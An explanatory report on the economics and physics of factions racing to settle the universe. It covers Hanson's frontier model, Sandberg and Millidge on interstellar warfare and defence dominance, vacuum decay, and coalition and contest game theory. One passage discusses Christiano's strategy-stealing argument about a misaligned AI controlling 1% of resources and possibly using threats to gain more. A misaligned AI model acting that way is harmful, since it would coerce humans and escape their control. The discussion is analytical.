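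Some arming is mainly for show, as when a government mobilises troops to prove its resolve. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate how much of the benefit of being thought strong is used up by such displays. If that benefit always rises by β% when others think a faction is 1% stronger, and the cost of a given display always falls by σ% when the faction really is 1% stronger, displays use up β/(β + σ) of the benefit. That is half if β and σ are equal, and a quarter if σ is three times as large as β. Making displays more expensive does not reduce this share, because factions then make smaller displays that cost just as much in total.

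These fractions are harder to apply to the whole universe. Two factions that share one solar system cannot spend half of 20 billion galaxies on a race, because they don't have those galaxies yet. Each would spend everything it had, and the total would still be tiny compared with the prize. A race that starts from one place can use up much of the universe only if the racers keep spending the resources they gain along the way.

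### A wildfire between the stars

Hanson's 1998 model describes such a race. Colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars. Each seed uses the resources it finds to build a colony, which later launches its own seeds. The first seed to land at an empty oasis owns it, since Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists want different things, and each colony is free to act on its own preferences. Technology has stopped improving, and the fastest colonists have already pulled ahead of the rest.

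The race to settle new oases selects for speed. Suppose each frontier colony launches 1,000 seeds, and ten survive to found new colonies. One colony instead spends the same resources on 500 faster seeds, of which two survive. Its descendants still multiply, and they reach new oases first, so they eventually make up the frontier. Still faster strategies can then overtake them, until only one seed per colony survives on average, when any faster strategy would die out. Colonists who set aside resources for happy lives or wilderness fall behind, even if everyone would have preferred a slower race.

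The same pressure makes colonists devote enormous resources to seeds that can survive the journey. Suppose the risk of destruction is the same for every light year and only one seed in a trillion arrives. Halving the risk per light year would raise a seed's chance of arriving to one in a million, since a million is the square root of a trillion. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each of these safer seeds.

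Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists who fall behind still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of settling down. They consume whatever supports rapid growth, but they may leave most starlight and most of the stars' mass untouched, because large projects to collect these would take too long to benefit them. Slower colonists with other goals could then still use much of the universe. The 1998 model does not cover these later waves, though Hanson notes that a second wave from the same place, moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach less than half the volume.

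Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) gave a less bleak account of what would happen behind the frontier. A colony could leave a few settlers behind while losing very little speed, and they could develop the oasis and then resettle the empty ones around it. Regions far behind the frontier might end up full of life. But selection at the frontier works slightly against leaving anyone behind, so the colonies that do might have arbitrary reasons. The long-term use of a galaxy could then depend on accidental traits of the racers who passed through it.

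Cooperation within a region might also limit the damage. Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list in March 1998 that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, so the interiors might remain relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last very long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

All these outcomes depend on colonists escaping control. While the region around Earth is growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced fleets to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Hanson explains that once its growth slows, colonists who are far enough ahead can ignore it. An agreement to limit the race therefore has to take effect before too many independent colonists leave. Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, so his model is better read as a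 warning than as a forecast.

### Whether the speed limit caps the waste

The colonists in Hanson's model burn resources because more resources buy more speed. But nothing can travel faster than light, and Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, argues that expansion therefore takes few resources. Suppose a civilisation can convert matter perfectly into energy, and it turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The probes then travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. If half the resources become probes, they travel at 87% of the speed of light. If only a tenth do, they travel at 99.5%, so the civilisation gets a 15% increase in speed but has four-fifths fewer probes.

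Dust and gas lower the practical speed limit. At nearly the speed of light, a collision with a grain of dust can destroy a probe, and thin interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A long, thin probe could go somewhat faster, but beyond some speed more energy would still be of little use. He concludes that powering the expansion would take only a very small part of the resources it could reach.

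However, a faction that has no reason to put more resources into speed, because its probes already travel at the limit, can still improve its chances by launching more of them. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets, since any of them might arrive first if a rival's probe fails on the way. The race then resembles the standard contest again, with each side's chance of winning depending on its share of the probes.

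Selection also has less time to work if the journeys are long. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, and he assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one voyage. Sandberg's probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, so there are far fewer generations between Earth and the edge of the reachable universe. To see how much this matters, suppose two factions start out equal. One puts everything it has into expansion, while the other diverts a small part of its growth in each generation to its own goals (figures calculated for this report):

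| Generations | Share held by a faction that diverts 1% | Share held by a faction that diverts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 49.98% |
| 100 | 27% | 49.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 47.5% |

A faction that diverts 1% almost disappears after a thousand generations but loses little after ten. If Sandberg is right about long voyages, the universe may be too small for the fastest colonists to crowd out everyone else.

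In his model, however, if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send faster probes to every destination and take all of them. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets, but the stronger group could respond in the same way, so the weaker group has a reason to prepare in secret.

A slower group could gather resources before racing. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system launches at once for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group would need 361 years without gathering more resources. If it first collects them from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes later and arrive after 214 years. Collecting for less than seven years would not be enough, and collecting for more than 40 would give the first group too long a lead. The first group could have prevented this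 by claiming the nearby stars itself.

A head start matters little over very long distances. On a journey of a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Factions that expect their technology to improve should therefore wait, and could use the time to negotiate. But Sandberg warns that early conflicts could waste a great deal if the factions leave without good rules.

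### Rivals who enjoy the race

When a faction that wants paperclips and a faction that wants staples burn a galaxy to reach the next one sooner, both lose matter they would rather have kept. They have good reason to agree on a slower pace, if each can check that the other is keeping to it. Likewise, two states that would both like to spend less on missiles have good reason to agree on limits they can verify.

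Other rivals might value growth or the consumption of resources for its own sake. Writers on the far future call such values locust-like. A locust-like faction wants to burn galaxies, whereas other factions might burn one reluctantly in order to use the next for something else. A slower race would therefore give the locust-like faction less of what it wants, just as fewer paperclips would for the paperclip faction.

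A faction can also be partly like this. In the contest for a prize worth 100, suppose one of the two rivals gets half a unit of value from every unit it spends on the race. It then spends 44 while the other spends 22, and it wins two times out of three. It can expect to gain 44, while its ordinary rival can expect only 11, instead of the 25 it would expect against another ordinary faction. Both could still do better by cancelling the race and giving the first faction 60% of the prize, which would leave it with 60 and its rival with 40.

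The more a faction values burning resources compared with using them in other ways, the less such a deal can offer it. A faction that valued both equally would lose nothing, by its own standards, by using up more resources than everyone else to win. It would win almost every time, so it would refuse any share much smaller than the whole. A locust-like faction that was too weak to win might accept a border instead, but it would burn everything on its own side. Only rivals who don't care what happens outside their own share would find that tolerable.

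If agreement is impossible, the other factions can stop such a faction only by preventing it from arising or becoming strong. They could forbid anyone to create minds with locust-like values, or limit who may leave the solar system and how fast their settlements may grow. These measures would need an authority that could watch everyone for a very long time and decide whose goals were acceptable. That authority might abuse its power, or suppress harmless experiments along with dangerous ones. Factions would have to weigh these risks against a danger that may never appear, since nobody knows whether burning resources gives a lasting advantage or how many would choose to live that way.

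### Copying the winning strategy

Locust-like values are an exception to a more hopeful argument that a faction's goals should not affect how well it competes. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano asks what would happen if humans controlled 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controlled the other 1%. He describes Jessica Taylor's argument that the humans would keep their 99%. If they divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

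This relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-term future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. The same reasoning applies to any factions. If the best plan is to settle galaxies as fast as possible and use them only later, people who want happy lives can follow it just as well as people who want paperclips, because they need to act differently only when they start using the galaxies.

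Carrying a goal should slow a probe down very little, because instructions about what to do after the race would add only a tiny amount to the large store of technical knowledge it already needs. If these instructions made the probe slower by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years. Chance differences between probes' routes would matter far more.

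But a faction may be unable or unwilling to copy its rivals for several reasons:

- It may refuse to use certain means. A faction that keeps its word cannot copy a rival that wins by breaking treaties.
- The winning strategy may itself be what the faction wants to prevent. If the quickest way to settle a galaxy uses workers that suffer, animal welfarists would probably refuse to use them.
- It may have something fragile to protect. Deep ecologists have to keep Earth's ecosystems alive throughout the race, while a faction that wants paperclips can leave nothing behind worth attacking.
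- Its goals may be harder to explain or measure. It is easier to count paperclips than to check whether a society is wise, so it may also be easier to build machines and institutions that reliably produce them.
- It may be more careful. A faction that stops to ask whether its goals are right loses time to one that never wonders.

Taylor's argument also concerns games with a fixed total to be won. If the AI could destroy much of that total, it might use threats to get more than its 1%.

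Not all of these differences favour ruthless factions. A faction that keeps its promises is easier to trust and may find more partners, and one that many others can tolerate has fewer enemies. The assumption is most plausible for patient factions with linear returns, which want resources for later and have few scruples about how they get them. It is much less plausible for people who want to live well during the race, because they cannot postpone everything they value until it is over.

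### Whether competition will stop shaping values

Evolution favoured animals that left more offspring, and people have often adopted the customs of societies that grew richer or won wars. If every faction could copy the winning strategy, competition would no longer favour some values over others. The mixture of goals at that point might then last as long as anyone was left to pursue them.

Digital minds make this easier to imagine. Living things change a little whenever they reproduce, which gives selection new variants, but a computer can compare several copies of its goals and correct any errors. A probe's distant descendants could therefore want exactly what the probe wanted. The limited size of the reachable universe would also leave little time for small advantages to add up. A single government, or a treaty among all the factions, could end the competition before it had much effect.

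Copying goals exactly is not enough, however, if a faction has to design successors more capable than itself. It also needs to check that they will want what it wants, which takes time and resources. A faction that is happy for any descendants to hold power, whatever they value, can skip most of these checks. It can experiment with new kinds of mind and send out copies that it might not be able to control. Some countries founded colonies that later broke away but still spread the parent country's language and customs across the world.

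Extreme carelessness also fails, because a faction that never checks its successors soon has none that resemble it. Competition might therefore favour moderate care, with values that keep changing slowly. A single government would not necessarily stop this. Its departments, advisers and copies could still compete with each other for influence, and those that valued influence for its own sake might gain more of it.

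The strength of this pressure depends on how much each check slows a faction's growth and how often the faction has to repeat it. The table above suggests that careful factions would almost vanish after a thousand generations if checking took 1% of their growth, but would lose very little if it took 0.01%. Checking probably slows growth most while technology is still changing, because factions have to check every improved design again. Once there is nothing left to invent, a faction can check one design thoroughly and copy it for ever. Competition may therefore shape values most before factions have settled much of space, while they are still redesigning themselves and their successors.

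Even a faction whose values never change must eventually stop racing if it wants to use what it has won. It can safely stop only if it can defend its galaxies against rivals that are still expanding.

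## Whether distant territory can be taken by force

A faction that wants to stop racing and start using its galaxies needs to know whether it can keep them. A setting is defence-dominant if holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it.

In a simple contest model, the amount a defender must spend to deter an attack depends on how large its advantage is. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 to both sides, the defender spends *d* on protecting it, and an attacker must spend *r* times as much as the defender for an even chance of taking it. An attacker that spends *x* then wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *rd*). This probability rises fastest at the start, at a rate of 1/(*rd*) per unit spent, so no attack is worthwhile if *rd* is at least 1. The defender can therefore deter attack by spending a thousandth of the galaxy's value if *r* is 1,000, but must spend all of it if *r* is 1.

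If territory is easy to defend, the first settlers keep what they reach, and a faction that makes no deal can expect to keep roughly what it already has. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that the first allocation of star systems could then last indefinitely, whether factions settle them on a "finders keepers" basis or buy them at auction. This gives factions more reason to race to settle first. If territory is easy to seize, early borders do little to determine who holds it later, and every faction has to keep arming.

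### A war between two galaxies

Millidge (2025) gives the fullest treatment in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagines a war between two civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each uses the energy of all its galaxy's stars and has nothing left to invent. He concludes that a well-prepared defender has a large advantage. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the argument in a 2026 video and reached the same conclusion.

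All of this rests on physical reasoning, because nobody has observed a war between planets or galaxies. Millidge warns that he is not a physicist. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light, and he leaves out spying, hacking and propaganda. The closest thing to evidence is that nobody has destroyed Earth, although a powerful neighbour could have seen signs of life here for hundreds of millions of years. This is weak evidence, because if someone had destroyed Earth, we would not be here to consider the question.

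### Lasers

An advanced civilisation might get most of its power from Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that surround a star and capture its light. Each could also power a laser. Millidge supposes that together these lasers could aim 10³⁵ watts at a region a few hundred kilometres across in the other galaxy. Breaking Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so such a beam would do it in about a millisecond. (Millidge's figure of 10 microseconds and Wiblin's of a few microseconds are both too short.) The beam travels at the speed of light, so the victim gets no warning.

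However, a beam spreads as it travels. Its width at the target is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the aperture (the width of the laser array). For green light (500 nanometres) sent to Andromeda, the wavelength times the distance is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ square metres. Millidge mentions apertures thousands of kilometres across. An aperture of 5,000 kilometres would produce a spot 2.4 million kilometres wide. A 300-kilometre spot would need an array about 40 million kilometres across, or about a quarter of the distance from Earth to the Sun.

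*Is space warfare really defense-dominant*, an anonymous online critique, points out this mistake but overcorrects. It puts the required aperture at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least 2,500 times too large.

Even with this correction, the light could still destroy a planet. An array 40 million kilometres across would fit inside a Dyson sphere. Even if the apertures were 5,000 kilometres across, about one part in 35,000 of the light would hit Earth, enough to break it apart in roughly half a minute.

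The defender's main protection is delay. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker's information is 5 million years old when the beam gets there. If a space habitat changes its speed by one metre per second soon after the attacker sees it, it could by then be 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expects it, ignoring the pull of nearby stars. Covering the area where it might be would take about 10¹⁸ beam spots, each 300 kilometres wide. At a thousand shots per second, that would take 35 million years, during which the habitat would keep moving.

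Planets may be harder to hit than Millidge and Wiblin suggest. Both treat stars and planets as easy targets because their orbits are predictable, but to land a narrow beam on Earth, an attacker would have to predict its average velocity over 5 million years to within about 40 billionths of a metre per second. For a Dyson sphere as wide as Earth's orbit, the margin is about a millimetre per second.

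### Fast projectiles

An attacker could instead launch solid objects at close to the speed of light. These objects need no explosives, because a collision at that speed releases enormous energy. Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and small engines to find targets as it approaches and steer towards a moving habitat.

But the light from its launch arrives first. How much warning the defender gets depends on the projectile's speed and on when the defender first sees it (worked out from those speeds):

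| Distance at which the target first sees it | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (at launch) | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 light years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 1 light hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

Millidge thinks the defender will usually see projectiles early enough, even though a launch might go unnoticed among a galaxy's other activity and the attacker could keep its projectiles cold and dark. The projectiles would have little to hide among between galaxies, and a defender could place sensors far outside its own galaxy and scatter dust along the likely routes, so that projectiles would light up when they hit the dust.

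The defender only has to blind a projectile's sensors or push it sideways by more than it can correct, rather than destroy it. The projectile will then almost certainly fly through the galaxy without hitting anything. The anonymous critique objects that deflection takes far more than a nudge, calculating that moving a billion-kilogram projectile 100 kilometres off course within its last light hour would take about 10²⁰ joules. But this figure supports Millidge, because accelerating that projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes at least 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much.

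Enough projectiles could still overwhelm the defence. Millidge imagines as many as 10¹⁸, timed to arrive in waves. If each defensive station can stop a thousand per second, a billion stations would need about 12 days to stop them all. The attacker could also send the whole wave at one region, out of range of most of the stations. It might destroy that region, but it would have used a great deal of resources and would own nothing there.

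### Invasion fleets

An attacker has to slow down and land before it can own anything in the target galaxy. Machinery at home can launch its ship, but nobody at the destination will help the ship stop. If the ship brakes with rockets, it must carry the fuel all the way.

The relativistic rocket equation gives the fuel a ship needs to stop. If the ship's speed is *v* and its exhaust speed is *w*, both as fractions of the speed of light, then its mass before braking divided by its mass afterwards is ((1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*)) raised to the power 1/(2*w*). For a ship at half the speed of light with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, that is (1.5/0.5)⁵ = 3⁵ = 243, so each tonne that arrives needs 242 tonnes of fuel to stop it. Wiblin's estimate that the braking equipment roughly doubles the load is much too low for such an engine.

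| Speed before braking | Exhaust at 5% of light speed | Exhaust at 10% | Exhaust at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 59,049 | 243 | 3 |
| 80% | 3.5 billion | 59,049 | 9 |
| 90% | 6 trillion | 2.5 million | 19 |

These ratios rule out a large fleet with ordinary engines but not a small one. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) studied how to settle empty galaxies with self-replicating machines that weigh 30 grams on arrival. They calculate that such a machine, using a fusion engine, needs a launch mass of about 20 kilograms to brake from half the speed of light. The result depends heavily on the engine, and a later forum post, *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass*, reports doubts about whether engines can reach the exhaust speeds Armstrong and Sandberg assumed. If they cannot, settling an empty galaxy becomes much harder too.

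A ship could also brake with a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas in space and uses no fuel. The anonymous critique is right that this weakens the argument from the rocket equation. But the sail would not help the ship hide, because the drag heats the gas and makes it glow. A braking rocket would also be visible, because it would have to point its exhaust at the defender. Millidge expects the braking to last thousands of years.

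Anything that lands then faces an opponent that has had millions of years to occupy every useful site. *Against the Empire* (2008), a paper on why advanced civilisations might not expand, also argues that expansion takes far more resources once a coloniser has to conquer occupied sites. Millidge therefore thinks an invasion could work only after a long bombardment. Small replicating machines might then settle in the wreckage and build lasers that fire from hundreds of light years away instead of millions. The attacker would have to plan this almost blind, because it could not see the effect of its first shot until 5 million years after firing.

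### Targets that cannot move

The defender's advantage depends on how it arranges its civilisation. Millidge advises the defender to take the hydrogen out of its stars and spread that hydrogen among billions of habitats that change course at random. Attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". He also suggests hiding important structures behind a black hole, but the critique points out that the black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards and can concentrate it on whatever is behind.

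Spreading out has its own drawbacks. Dyson spheres and power plants around black holes may be the most efficient structures anyone can build, but they cannot move out of the way of an attack. Messages between scattered habitats are slow, so no single mind can be both very large and very fast. If every faction gives up a fifth of its output to stay mobile, a fifth of the universe's value is lost even if no one fights. That loss is part of what factions give up to hold a galaxy.

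Some factions would lose much more than others if attacked. The animal welfarists could run happy minds in mobile habitats, but the deep ecologists want living planets, which have to stay near their stars. An agent that wants to build one enormous brain would have to put everything it values in one place. Defence dominance protects the deep ecologists and the brain-building agent least, so they have more reason than the others to want a treaty.

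A threat of retaliation could partly protect defenders. *MAD with Aliens* (2013), which applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to interstellar conflict, assumes that no defence is certain to work. But it argues that a force capable of a perfect first strike is much harder to build than one that can retaliate. A few habitats far from any star, or ships that left before the attack, could survive and strike back. This threat deters an attacker that also has assets it cannot move.

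### Why distance matters so much

All these advantages shrink at shorter range. The table shows how far a target that changes its speed by one metre per second can move while light travels from it to an attacker and back:

| Distance between attacker and target | Round trip at the speed of light | Movement of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 kilometres, near Earth | 0.27 seconds | 27 centimetres |
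| 12 light minutes, such as Earth to Mars | 24 minutes | 1.4 kilometres |
| 4 light years, between neighbouring stars | 8 years | 250,000 kilometres |
| 100,000 light years, across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 6 billion kilometres |
| 2.5 million light years, to Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometres |

Within a planetary system, a laser can hit almost any visible target. Millidge (2017), in *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy*, called planets a "deathtrap" in a war at this scale, because an independent settlement in space could redirect an asteroid at a planet, which would have little defence. In his later essay, he still gives defenders a small advantage in wars between neighbouring star systems or between factions sharing a galaxy, but considers the two sides much more evenly matched there.

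In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg similarly concludes that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are extremely dangerous. A base on Mars is safer today because a missile would take months to arrive. Better ships may later make each planetary system so easy to cross that rivals could hardly share one. Across a galaxy, a war might again take too long to organise. On the largest scales, the expansion of space carries rivals so far apart that even signals cannot pass between them. He is tentative about all of this and says it partly depends on unknown physics.

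So the dangerous period comes early, while the factions still live around one star or have only just arrived in a galaxy. Millidge expects short wars where two groups of settlers reach the same galaxy at about the same time. A treaty that lasted until each faction had its own galaxies might need much less enforcement afterwards. The defender's advantage might not last, however. Forethought notes that castles and trenches also favoured the defender until someone invented a way past them, but suggests that the advantage could last this time if nothing important remains to be invented.

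### Destroying what nobody can conquer

Sandberg gives another reason why conquest would not be worthwhile. In his study of races through space, he assumes that nobody can gain by seizing a rival's resources, because a defender that is about to lose them can burn them first. The invader would then have used up its own resources and gained nothing. He makes an exception for an invader that wants something other than resources.

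That exception matters a great deal among factions that care what happens everywhere. A faction that mainly wants its rival to stop using a galaxy can achieve this by destroying the galaxy. In the interview, Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and has a neighbour whose way of life causes pain. Such a civilisation could attack without a fleet and would have no reason to preserve its neighbour's stars.

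In the earlier model, a faction loses *k* for each unit its rival uses, so it gains *k* by destroying a rival's galaxy worth 1. The defender must devote *k*/*r* to defense to make an attack unprofitable. With *r* at 1,000, that is 0.2% of the galaxy's value if *k* is 2, but all of it if *k* is 1,000. The real figures would be higher, since *r* is probably lower for destroying a galaxy than for taking it. Wiblin suggests that an attacker with a specific complaint could get what it wants with fewer resources by negotiating, which is plausible if the defender can change its methods without giving up much.

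Writers disagree about how much an attacker could destroy. *The nutshell kings* (2022), a defence of space settlement, criticises the philosopher Torres for assuming that someone will build weapons that can destroy galaxies, and argues that nothing suggests such weapons are possible. Millidge's lasers would come close to such a weapon if anyone could build and aim them. They could destroy a planet around each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars in about eight years, at one millisecond per planet.

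Vacuum decay would be far worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If some event pushed a tiny region into a lower one, that region would expand as a bubble at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it met. *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025) calculates that if a bubble started a million light years away and expanded one kilometre per second slower than light, the first signal would reach us only about three years before the bubble did. Dodging, sensors and lasers would all be useless against it.

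Nobody knows whether anyone could cause vacuum decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey in which 20 experts estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could do so. Eleven said 0%, some of them because vacuum decay has not happened in the universe's long history. Five said between 90% and 100%, because a civilisation with such technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. Part of this disagreement seems to be about what "arbitrarily advanced" means, and 20 opinions are weaker evidence than a theory would be.

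Sandberg calls vacuum decay a local problem, because the bubble it creates could never reach galaxies that the expansion of space is carrying away fast enough. A bubble that started here today would still eventually destroy almost all of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, but one that started in about 100 billion years, when expansion has cut the clusters of galaxies off from each other, would destroy only one cluster.

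Vacuum decay is useless for conquest because a faction that set off such a bubble would gain no territory and would usually destroy itself. It could still appeal to a faction that prefers an empty universe to the present one, and it would make a frightening threat. Being able to repel an invasion with few resources would not protect against either danger.

Millidge's conclusion also assumes that the two sides are about equally strong. Greater wealth alone does not make conquest worthwhile, because even a rich attacker loses by using more resources to take a galaxy than the galaxy is worth. But several factions that hate the same neighbour can pool their resources. Suppose *r* is 1,000 and ten factions each have a *k* of 200 towards one galaxy. The defender could deter any one of them by spending a fifth of its galaxy's value. If all ten acted together, destroying the galaxy would be worth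 2,000 to them, and the defender would have to spend twice the galaxy's value, which is more than it has.

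## When coalitions form and when they hold

Ten factions together can destroy a galaxy that none of them could profitably attack alone. A defender's safety therefore depends on whether its enemies can form a coalition and keep it together. An example with three factions shows how hard that can be. Suppose any two of them can take everything from the third without loss.

Suppose three factions, A, B and C, each start with a third of the resources. A and B can take C's share and have half each. C then has nothing, so it can offer A 60% to change sides and keep 40% for itself. B, now left out, can offer C half, which is more than C's 40%. This can go on forever because, whatever the split, two of the factions could do better at the expense of the third.

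In game theory, the "core" is the set of divisions from which no subgroup could profit by breaking away. Here the core is empty. If the shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, a pair could gain by breaking away unless its two members already had everything, so a division in the core would need *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *c* each to be at least 1. Adding the three conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, which is impossible because the shares add up to 1, making the left side 2.

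A deal can be stable if war would be destructive enough. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, a pair that attacks gets only 1 − *d*, and the condition becomes 2 ≥ 3(1 − *d*). A three-way deal can hold once fighting destroys at least a third of the prize. At exactly a third, only an equal split works. Above that, any split works as long as no faction has more than *d*, so 40–30–30 is stable if war destroys 40%. With more factions, war has to be more destructive for a deal to hold. If there are 101 factions and any 51 of them can take everything, no deal is stable unless fighting destroys almost half the prize.

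The cycle of offers also depends on every faction always wanting more. Suppose A and B are each fully satisfied with 10% of the universe, while C values each additional percent equally. If they split it 10–10–80, C would like to bribe A to help rob B, but A has no use for a larger share, so even a tiny risk is enough reason to refuse. If only one faction can be fully satisfied, the other two can still gain by robbing it.

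### Factions that nobody can do without

*The Core*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes four parties, A, B, C and D, dividing $100 million by vote. With an ordinary majority, the core is empty. If the rules require 80% of the votes, every winning coalition needs both A and B, plus either C or D. The core then contains every way of dividing the whole $100 million between A and B.

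C and D get nothing, although A and B need one of them. If C asked for $10 million, D could offer to do the same job for $5 million, and C could then ask for less. A and B are veto players, meaning nobody can win without them. A faction that controlled the only place from which probes could leave the solar system would also be a veto player.

A faction's power may also depend on how much it already has. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, study a model in which a stronger group can take resources from a weaker one. With three agents, they find that the core contains at most six allocations. If power is just wealth, these are the allocations in which one agent has everything or two agents have half each. The two rich agents cannot rob each other because they are equally strong. They also cannot safely give the third agent anything, since even 1% would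 let it tip the balance between them.

### What each member adds

A coalition that wins still has to divide what it has won. One well-known rule for doing so is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Each member's share is the average amount it would add to the total by joining, taken over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

When any two of three factions can win, the second to arrive always gets the credit for the win. Each faction is second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third. Among the four parties that need 80% of the votes, C completes a winning coalition only if it arrives third, after A and B. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so C gets a twelfth of the money (8.3%), as does D. A and B get 41.7% each.

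This rule may seem fairer to C and D than the core does, because their shares reflect the fact that A and B need one of them. But it does not make a coalition stable. It gives three equal factions a third each, and any two of them can still do better by taking the other's share.

### Why an alliance may not pay

In these examples, the stronger side is certain to win. But in a contest where each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two factions may gain nothing by joining forces against a third.

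Suppose A and B ally against C for a prize worth *V*, and each ally decides for itself how much to spend. Let *w* be the value of an allied victory to each ally, *X* the allies' combined spending, *Y* C's spending and *S* the total. The alliance wins with probability *X*/*S*, so one more unit of spending by an ally raises the alliance's chance by *Y*/*S*². The allies therefore spend until *wY*/*S*² = 1, and C spends until *VX*/*S*² = 1. Together these conditions give *X*/*Y* = *w*/*V*, so the alliance wins with probability *w*/(*w* + *V*).

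If the allies have a binding agreement to split the prize, *w* is *V*/2 and they win a third of the time. Each spends *V*/18, so each can expect to gain *V*/6 − *V*/18 = *V*/9. That is exactly what each would get by fighting alone against two rivals. The next table gives the results for a prize worth 100 (calculated from these formulas):

| What happens after an allied victory | Value of that victory to each ally | Alliance's chance of winning | Expected gain for each ally | Expected gain for C |
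|---|---|---|---|---|
| The allies fight each other for the prize | 25 | 20% | 3 | 64 |
| They split it equally | 50 | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| They build a future that both want | 100 | 50% | 37.5 | 25 |
| For comparison: no alliance | – | – | 11.1 | 11.1 |

The allies spend too little because each gets only half the benefit of its own spending. Together they spend a quarter of what they would have spent separately. This saves resources but cuts the chance that one of them wins from two-thirds to one-third. The two effects cancel out, so each ally's expected gain stays at 11.1, while C's quadruples. If A and B could also commit to a joint level of spending, each would expect to gain 12.5, only slightly more than before.

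Agents do much worse in an alliance than alone if they expect to fight their allies afterwards. Winning only gets them into a second contest, which is worth 25 to each, so they have little reason to put effort into the first.

When allies pursue a shared future, neither has to give up part of the prize. Two groups of animal welfarists who want the same thing hardly need a treaty, since each already benefits when the other wins. For other factions, an alliance is worthwhile whenever each values a joint victory more than half as much as a victory of its own. For example, the faction that wants blissful minds and the one that wants wise minds could use their winnings to create minds that are both. Each values this about 71% as much as its favourite use of the winnings, so each could expect to gain about 21 in an alliance instead of 11 without one.

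### Prizes that do not shrink when more people share them

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups are generally worse than small ones at pursuing their interests. Vilfredo Pareto had earlier given the example of a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. That person will fight hard for the measure, while the thousand will barely resist it.

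Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, point out that the claim that small groups are more effective is hard to reconcile with the old advice to divide and conquer. If the claim were true, a ruler who split up his enemies would face stronger opposition. By the same reasoning, C in the table above should be pleased when A and B form an alliance to split the prize.

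Their model has two features that can reverse Olson's conclusion. The first is that a prize can be partly public and partly private. Every member of the winning group enjoys the public part in full, however many members there are, but they have to divide the private part. A ban on torture is a public prize for everyone who wants one, whereas a thousand galaxies for building shrines to oneself are a private prize.

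The second is that effort may become more costly the more of it a person has already made. Someone who gives an hour a week to a cause can easily spare it, but the fortieth hour is much harder to find. The same is true of a faction that gives up its least useful galaxies first. The effect of both features is easiest to see when a group of nine competes with a single rival. The table shows the group's chance of winning (worked out from Esteban and Ray's formulas):

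| How the cost rises with each member's effort | The members divide the prize | Each member enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 10% | 50% |
| With the square of effort | 50% | 75% |
| With the fourth power of effort | 75% | 84% |

Olson's conclusion is clearest in the top left corner, where effort has a constant cost and the prize is entirely private. Esteban and Ray prove that a larger group is always more likely to win when costs rise faster than the square of effort, even if its members have to divide the whole prize. For the right-hand column, where the prize is fully public, *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* reports that earlier models had already shown that a larger group is at least as likely to win as a smaller one.

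Most prizes are part public and part private, and the public part becomes more important as a group grows. Suppose each member would get 1 from the public part of a victory and an equal share of a private part worth 10. The public part would then be a sixth of what each member gets in a group of two, and half in a group of ten. If costs rise with effort to the power of 1.5, new members are sure to make the group more likely to win once the public part reaches half.

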